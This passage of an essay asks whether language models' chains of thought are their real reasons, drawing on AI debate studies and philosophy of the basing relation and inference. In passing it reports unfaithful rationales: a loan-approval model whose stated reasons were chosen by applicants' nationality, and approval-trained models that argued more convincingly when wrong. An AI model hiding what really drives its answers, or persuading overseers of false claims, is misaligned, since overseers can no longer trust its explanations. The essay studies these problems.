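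| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

With three of the four methods, the mixed debates beat debates that used only the better model. Mixing helped most with the two simplest methods, perhaps because the others' more elaborate rules interfered. But *PACE* (2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues compared the mixed debates only with single chains of thought, not with a vote. The improvement could have come entirely from combining two models' answers, rather than from the arguments.

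*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with voting in 230 mixed teams of small models. Three models either debated for three rounds or voted using nine separate answers, with each model represented in the same proportion as in the debate. Voting was slightly more accurate and used less compute. It was also substantially more accurate than the best single model, so mixing models was worthwhile even though debate was not.

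That result partly answers the objection. If different models all made the same mistakes, pooling their votes would be no more accurate than using the best one. The models seem to have different strengths, but they are poor at using argument to determine which of them is right.

The same study also casts doubt on Pecher's claim that diversity drives the gains from debate. Teams with models from more families did no better once the researchers controlled for the members' ability. Pecher's mixed groups, unlike his uniform ones, contained models of very different ability. The weaker models in the mixed groups may therefore have gained from having stronger partners, even if diversity itself did not help.

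Some results are more favorable to debate. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a mixed system scored 52.53% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when its models simply voted. It scored 53.03% when other models read the debate before voting, and 54.04% with a weighted vote of both groups. These percentages are consistent with the common 198-question version of the test, on which the largest gain would be three questions.

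Training might make debate more useful. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) prepared models for debate. A team combining two generations of Qwen models gained the most from debating, an average of 5.0 points, and improved on all four tests. The most accurate team, however, was built from a single base model. Being able to use an opponent's argument may matter more than having an unusual opponent, and developers may have to train this ability deliberately.

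### Giving every answer an advocate

If models give in too easily, researchers can assign them sides to defend. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue against each other before a human judge. The judge wouldn't need to know the answer, only to tell which case held up better. As Pecher explains, the proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

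This arrangement is closer to the argumentative theory than the procedure of Du and colleagues. The debaters can't swap positions, and each has an incentive to find flaws that the other has an incentive to hide. The judge has no answer of their own to defend. According to Zhang and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive models could make debate more effective. Under the theory, we would expect this only where the judge can check what the debaters say. Otherwise, persuasive debaters could make the judge less accurate, much as training on approval made some of Wen and colleagues' models more convincing when they were wrong.

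A single model can also argue every side, as in *Let's Argue Both Sides*. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggested that people judge most everyday arguments quickly and by intuition, and that models trained on human communication might have learned to do the same. In one version of their method, the model argues for and against each possible answer, then ranks the answers. In the other, it writes down what would have to be true for each answer to be right, then chooses the answer whose assumptions are most plausible.

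Both versions make a lone reasoner come up with the opposing arguments that someone else would normally supply, as Koriat and colleagues did when they asked people for reasons against their own answers.

The method helped larger models less. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, it added an average of 3.2 points for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, 2.7 for medium-sized ones and 1.0 for the two largest. Elsewhere, the paper gives the first two figures as 2.9 and 2.3. The method worked best when the task was to judge arguments. GPT-4o-mini's score on a test of argument quality rose from 51.3% to about 72%, but Llama 3 70B's score on common-sense questions fell from 80.3% to 75.3%.

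The comparison by model size is weak. Only two models counted as large, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, which counted as medium. The smallest and largest models also have the same four scores on the test of argument quality, which looks like a copying error.

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy think larger models gained less because they can write convincing arguments for wrong answers, which makes the right one harder to pick out. If so, a model that is better at producing arguments isn't necessarily better at evaluating them. They propose having a weaker model write the arguments and a stronger one rank them, but they did not test this.

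Irving and colleagues' proposal has to work with a judge who may know less than the debaters, so it depends on an opponent to expose mistakes that the judge would miss. In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, the model ranks the arguments as soon as it has written them, so no opponent replies to any of them.

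## The lawyer who finds a good argument too late

A model that has switched to a hinted answer can still write a good argument for it. Does it give the answer for the reasons in that argument? Philosophers have long disagreed about the same question about people, and their best-known example comes from a 1971 paper by Keith Lehrer.

A lawyer's client seems to have committed seven murders, and everybody believes that he committed an eighth. But the lawyer is superstitious and trusts tarot cards completely. When the cards indicate that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, he believes it. He goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence. He understands the argument and can see that it is sound.

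But his faith in the cards, not the argument, convinces him. Like everyone else, he badly wants to believe that the police have found the killer of all eight victims, and only that faith is strong enough to overcome the wish. Without it, he would go back to thinking his client guilty. Lehrer held that the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge of his client's innocence. Korcz (2026) records in *Notes to The Epistemic Basing Relation* that Lehrer went on using similar examples in books until 2000.

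The basing relation holds between a belief and a reason when the person holds the belief for that reason. It matters because someone can have a good reason for a belief and ignore it. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, describe Sam, who has seen a reliable forecast giving a 95% chance of rain. She doesn't trust forecasts, and believes it will rain only because she woke up feeling sure of it. The forecast is good evidence, but it doesn't justify her belief because she doesn't base her belief on it.

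Simple cases like Sam's can't show which theory of basing is right. If she trusted the forecast, she would think it a good reason, and the forecast would make her believe it will rain. She doesn't trust it, so neither is true. The lawyer thinks his argument is a good reason for his belief, but it doesn't cause that belief.

### Causes, might-have-beens and beliefs about reasons

On a causal account, now the most common view, a person believes something for a reason only if the reason produces or sustains the belief. The lawyer's argument does neither, so it is not his reason. Alvin Goldman accepted this result and wrote that if the lawyer believes solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that he knows his client is innocent, or even that his belief is justified.

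The main difficulty for causal accounts is that one belief can cause another in the wrong way. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, becomes so rattled that he drops his tea, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause that belief, but it isn't his reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes several attempts to exclude such cases. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which excludes the Sylvia case but has the odd consequence that if someone infers *q* from *p* and then *t* from *q*, *p* is not among her reasons for believing *t*. Ru Ye proposes instead that a reason must cause the belief because the person thinks it supports the belief.

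Marshall Swain agreed with Lehrer about the lawyer but tried to keep a connection between reasons and causes. On his counterfactual account, a reason also counts if it *would* have caused the belief without the actual cause, supposing that the person still had both the reason and the belief. If the lawyer were convinced of his client's innocence without the cards, his wish to believe the opposite would have to be absent, since it would have prevented the conviction. Nothing else kept the argument from convincing him, so it would have done so, and Swain counts it as one of the lawyer's reasons.

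Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's account with the case of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time the pendulum takes to swing out and back. She also knows how to calculate the length from the period. Suppose she had never measured the pendulum but somehow still held both beliefs. Her belief about the period would then have led her to her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that she believes the length because of the period, when she actually worked out the period from the length. Swain could reply that she would need to make a further calculation, which his test shouldn't allow.

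The objection matters for answer-conditioned rationales because they are also derived from the answer they are supposed to support. When STaR marks "grocery cart" as the right answer, the model works out reasons that fit it. Those reasons might have led to "grocery cart" without the hint, but that doesn't show the model gave the answer because of them.

On a doxastic account (from the Greek word for belief), a person holds a belief for a reason if they believe the reason is a good one. The lawyer believes his argument is good, so it is his reason. But people can acquire such a belief too easily. Ezekiel accepts whatever his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be absurd to conclude that he now believes grass is green because he believes in God.

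Keith Korcz holds that a belief can be based on a reason in either of two ways. The reason can cause the belief in the right way, or the person can recognise it as a good reason, as long as this recognition comes from the reason and the belief themselves. Ezekiel's opinion doesn't meet the second condition because it comes from his leader. Critics call combining the two ad hoc. Korcz replies that people can take account of evidence either by responding to it or by reflecting on it.

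Bondy and Carter defend the doxastic verdict against the complaint that a person's reasons for a belief ought to explain why they hold it. They answer that not every explanation is causal. That may be true, but the lawyer's argument can explain only why his belief would be reasonable to hold, not why he formed it or why he will still hold it tomorrow.

### Three things to do with a reason

Part of the dispute comes from running together three acts. With a reason *p* and a conclusion *q*, a person can:

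- infer *q* from *p*;
- infer that *p* is a reason for *q*;
- offer *p* to other people as a reason for *q*.

When the lawyer finds the argument, he infers that the evidence is a reason to think his client innocent. He may then present the argument to the jury. Philosophers disagree about whether he also infers from the evidence that his client is innocent.

People can do any one of these things without the others. A pedestrian who sees a fast car infers that crossing is dangerous without thinking about reasons. Someone who is sure that Ira isn't in Paris can hear an argument that he is, and see that the premises support the conclusion without inferring it. A company spokesman can read out a technical argument that he doesn't follow.

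For Mercier and Sperber, judging that one claim supports another is itself an intuitive inference, and a person can make it about a conclusion she already believed. A writer can therefore make an inference even when a rationale justifies an answer already given. But she may have inferred only that the reasons support the answer, so her inference does not establish that the answer came from those reasons. Some justifications do not involve even this inference, as the spokesman's case shows.

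Mercier and Sperber also distinguish what happens inside a person's brain from what the person does. Intuitions about reasons come from processes that nobody chooses or observes. Accepting a conclusion because an argument seems strong enough is, in their words, "an epistemic decision that we take at a personal level". In a 2011 commentary on their article, the philosopher Keith Frankish likewise treated explicit reasoning as something people do. He argued that people could have adapted it from public argument to their own thinking.

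On this account, Lehrer's lawyer has done most of what reasoning involves. He has looked for reasons, found some and judged them correctly. But he had already accepted his client's innocence because of the cards, so these reasons aren't why he accepted it.

### Does inferring require seeing the connection?

The distinction between inferring *q* from *p* and inferring that *p* supports *q* would be less sharp if a person had to do the second to do the first. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, thinks that inference requires something like this. In his example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and concludes that the streets are wet, because rain makes them wet. On his view, the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion *because* of that. He applies this "taking condition" only to conscious reasoning, including quick and easy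 steps like this one.

The taking condition is meant to separate inference from cases where one belief merely causes another. It also seems to explain why it would be strange to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, think a weaker rule would explain this just as well. Perhaps a person can make an inference without any opinion about whether the premises support the conclusion, as long as they don't judge that the premises fail to support it.

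Boghossian's condition has two parts, and the lawyer meets only the first. He takes the evidence to prove his client's innocence, but he doesn't draw the conclusion for that reason. So he has not inferred the conclusion from the evidence.

Bondy and Carter reach the opposite verdict by defending a different version of the condition. They begin with an example by Ram Neta. Roderick, a philosopher on his deathbed, thinks that solving a famous problem was the only thing that gave his life worth. A colleague proves that his solution fails. Roderick believes that this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless, but he comes to believe the conclusion out of despair. He has all the right beliefs but hasn't inferred the conclusion from them. Bondy and Carter suggest that Roderick hasn't connected his own beliefs. To infer one belief from another, they say, a person must think of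 her own belief in the premise as a good reason for her own belief in the conclusion. They count anyone who holds both beliefs and thinks of them this way as having made the inference, whatever caused the belief in the conclusion.

Bondy and Carter support this with a simpler version of Lehrer's story. A lawyer works for scientists who have altered her brain so that evidence about her client's guilt has no effect on whether she believes he is guilty. She studies the evidence carefully, sees that it shows he is innocent, and fully believes that it supports her belief in his innocence. Bondy and Carter find it intuitive that she has inferred his innocence from the evidence. But the story is equally consistent with her having inferred only that the evidence supports his innocence, so their verdict depends more on their definition of inference than on the example. They accept that Lehrer's superstitious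 lawyer may lack knowledge, because he could easily have drawn a different card.

The taking condition also faces a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose someone infers *q* from *p*, and her taking *p* to support *q* is another belief. If this belief is an extra premise, she is now inferring *q* from two premises. The condition then requires her to take those two together to support *q*, which adds a third premise, and so on without end, so she never reaches *q*.

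Boghossian could say that the belief helps her apply a rule and isn't a premise. McHugh and Way reply that she would then have to recognise that the rule covers the present case, which looks like another inference. They raise a similar problem about what makes the belief reasonable. A detective might believe that fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler used it. She would normally infer this from a general principle about fingerprints, and that inference would need its own supporting judgement.

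Mercier and Sperber's theory could stop these regresses. If an unconscious mechanism produces the intuition that *p* supports *q*, Boghossian's condition doesn't apply to that mechanism. McHugh and Way accept that an intuition might make an inference reasonable without needing further reasons. But they point out that if the intuition isn't another premise, we still need to explain how it gets someone to draw the conclusion. Lehrer's lawyer illustrates the problem, since he sees the support as clearly as anyone but isn't persuaded by it.

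Children are another difficulty for the definition. In an example of Boghossian's, Luke is looking for Drew in a game of hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle against a tree. He decides that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were behind that tree, so he must be behind the hedge. Luke is clearly reasoning, but he may have no concept of one belief supporting another. Bondy and Carter think this underrates children, who ask "why" questions and understand that there are good and bad reasons. They even suggest that a gazelle staying downwind of a lioness has a rudimentary idea of what the lioness believes, which seems too much to attribute to a gazelle.

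Several philosophers have given up the condition. Wright (2012) concluded that it "should be dropped" after comparing inference with rational action. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. In a later paper, Boghossian himself wrote that quick inferences like the one about the rain seem to involve no state of taking the premises to support the conclusion.

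The dispute affects what counts as evidence that a language model inferred its answer from its stated reasons. If the taking condition is right, something in the network must represent those reasons as supporting the answer, and that representation must help produce the answer. The probes in the hint experiments looked for signs of the hint, not for such a representation. If the condition is wrong, the lack of such a representation wouldn't show that the model had failed to infer.

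### Giving and asking for reasons

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom describes assertion as a move in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who makes a claim commits herself to what follows from it and takes responsibility for defending it if challenged. Other people keep track of what she has committed herself to and whether she is entitled to it. On this view, justifying a claim to others is the basic case of inference, and we should understand silent reasoning by reference to it.

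Anyone who accepts this will find it strange to contrast justification with inference. Brandom, like Mercier and Sperber, gives priority to exchanges between people. But Mercier and Sperber are explaining why reasoning evolved, so experiments and evolutionary evidence bear on their claim. Brandom's claim is about what makes something an inference, and it could be true even if humans had evolved to reason for some other purpose.

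Once Lehrer's lawyer can present his argument and answer objections to it, he is entitled to claim that his client is innocent, however he came to believe it. This doesn't settle whether he believes it *because of* the argument. Some accounts of basing, which Bondy mentions in *Epistemic basing relation* (2017), would settle that too by appealing to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked for their reasons. The lawyer's reasons might then depend on who was asking, since he would cite the evidence in court and perhaps the cards to a friend. These accounts would also imply that the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings chose them for their quality, which is hard to accept.

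It is doubtful that a language model can take on responsibility in Brandom's sense. It can defend or withdraw a claim during a conversation, but it usually has nothing to lose if the claim is false. When ChatGPT invented precedents for Steven Schwartz, the court ordered Schwartz to produce copies. He had presented the claims as his own, so he had to answer for them. Perhaps a model's rationale becomes an offered reason in the full sense only when a person uses it as one.

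### Four rationales

These accounts are about beliefs, and it is controversial whether models have any. Nagel thinks there is "a meaningful sense" in which a model that consistently adds correctly believes that 3 + 6 = 9. But we can compare the accounts without settling this if we treat a model's stable tendency to give an answer as if it were a belief.

The table applies them to four kinds of rationale, with Lehrer's lawyer for comparison. It assumes that each rationale contains a good argument and that the model would judge it to be good. The causal, counterfactual and doxastic columns concern whether the model gives the answer for the stated reasons. The last two columns concern whether the model inferred the answer from those reasons and whether it is entitled to give it.

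| Case | Causal | Counterfactual | Doxastic | Boghossian's taking condition | Brandom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehrer's lawyer | No | Yes | Yes | Not inferred | Entitled, if he can defend the argument |
| Rationale written after the answer | No, unless it later sustains the answer | Yes, if it would have produced the answer | Yes | Not inferred | Entitled, if the model can defend it |
| Rationale written first, with the answer already settled | No | Yes, if it would have produced the answer | Yes | Not inferred | Entitled, if the model can defend it |
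| Rationale that settles the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inferred, if seeing the support led to the answer | Entitled, if the model can defend it |
| Rationale repaired after an objection, with the answer unchanged | Only if the new reason helps to sustain the answer | Yes, if it would have produced the answer | Yes | Only if the model draws the answer again because of the new reason | Entitled, if the repair meets the objection |

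The doxastic account and Brandom's view don't distinguish a rationale that determines an answer from one that only precedes it. Researchers who cut or alter a chain of thought to see whether the answer changes are applying something like the causal account. The causal account is the right one for predicting what a model will do on the next question, though it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is correct.

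Nagel describes a clear case of a rationale that determines the answer. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After seeing one sample problem with only its final answer, Google's PaLM model answered that 50 apples were left. Nagel conjectures that it was continuing a pattern, because the sample's answer, 11, was one more than the sum of its numbers, and the numbers in the new problem add up to 49. When the sample also showed its working, PaLM wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer. Across a large set of such problems, including the working in the sample raised PaLM's accuracy from 17.9% to 58.1%.

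McCain's version of the causal account need not leave out the subtraction, even though it came before the final step. A model can draw on all the earlier text when it writes its answer, so an early step can affect the answer directly.

Even when a rationale determines the answer, the reasoning in it may be bad. John Turri imagines two jurors who convict a man on the same strong evidence. One sees that the evidence makes his guilt very likely, while the other believes that it does because of a tea-leaf reading. Both have a good reason to convict, but only the first has reasoned well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a similar mistake when it concluded from a single failed trial that an equation had no further solutions. The conclusion was correct and the trial was relevant, but it didn't support a conclusion about every remaining number.

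A rationale can also give reasons that did cause the answer but omit the fact that mattered most. The model trained to approve Canadians' loans usually followed the analysis it had written, so on a causal account the stated reasons were among its real ones. But the applicant's nationality had determined which reasons it wrote.

A rationale written after an answer can later help sustain that answer. Suppose a model guesses correctly, explains its guess with a sound argument, and then keeps the answer when challenged because of that argument. On causal accounts that count whatever keeps a belief in place as a reason for it, the model now gives the answer because of the argument, although it didn't at first. Lehrer's lawyer would be in this position if the horror of the murders faded and the argument alone became enough to convince him.

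An objection can have the same effect. If it exposes a bad step, and the model replaces the step but keeps the answer, researchers could refute the new step too and see whether the model gives up the answer. A model that keeps finding replacements probably has some other basis for its answer. If the model changes its answer instead, researchers could test whether the content of the objection mattered by replacing the objection with "Are you sure?" A model that still changes its answer may be responding to the challenge rather than the argument.

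### Do models infer anything?

All of this could be irrelevant if models don't infer. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that models only appear to perform abduction, which means inferring a likely cause from its effects, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. When a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil, then say the battery is more likely. It seems to have compared two explanations, but on Floridi and colleagues' account, it has produced the sort of text people write when they explain car trouble, including the statement about which cause is most likely.

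Floridi and colleagues give several reasons for this. A model chooses each word according to probabilities learned from text. It has no experience of batteries or cold mornings, and it can't test a suggestion against the world unless somebody connects it to other tools. A person who sees smoke infers that there is a fire, while a model predicts that the word "fire" will follow. They don't think the newer reasoning models are an exception, because those models produce their chains of thought in the same way.

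Their argument gives little reason to deny that models offer reasons, if that means producing text that people can use as reasons. They explain why models are good at this and recommend using them to suggest hypotheses for people to check. They would deny that a model offers reasons as a person does, since they hold that it has no beliefs or intentions.

The argument bears more directly on judging that one thing is a reason for another. Floridi and colleagues hold that a model doesn't understand what an explanation is and can't tell whether its own explanations are true. They cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt told them to look for faults. This is evidence that those models, which are now old, judged arguments poorly. It doesn't show that they made no judgement at all. They did better when told to look for faults, which suggests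 that they had some ability to judge arguments.

Floridi and colleagues concede that a model performs an inference when it chooses the next word, but they call it "purely statistical". In their view, the model draws a conclusion about how a text continues, not about why a car won't start. The dispute is therefore over what models draw conclusions about.

Randomness can't settle that. Floridi and colleagues point out that whether a process counts as random may depend on how we describe it. For example, if Jones wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads, his clothes look random to anyone who hasn't seen the coin. A model can also run without random choices by always picking the most probable word. The use of statistics can't rule out abduction either, because Floridi and colleagues accept that a program for medical diagnosis can in effect infer the best explanation by calculating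 which disease is most probable. The program can do this without ever having been ill or understanding medicine.

Floridi and colleagues could reply that the variables in a diagnostic program stand for diseases and symptoms, while a language model works only with words. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. If a model's internal states represent the battery and the cold, it could meet Mercier and Sperber's definition of inference while predicting one word at a time, but it infers nothing about the car if they represent only patterns in text. Floridi and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether models develop an internal picture of the world, and knowing that models produce text by predicting words doesn't settle the question.

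Even if Floridi and colleagues are right, some chains of thought change the answer and others don't. Writing out the subtraction changed PaLM's answer from 50 apples to 9, whether or not we call that an inference.
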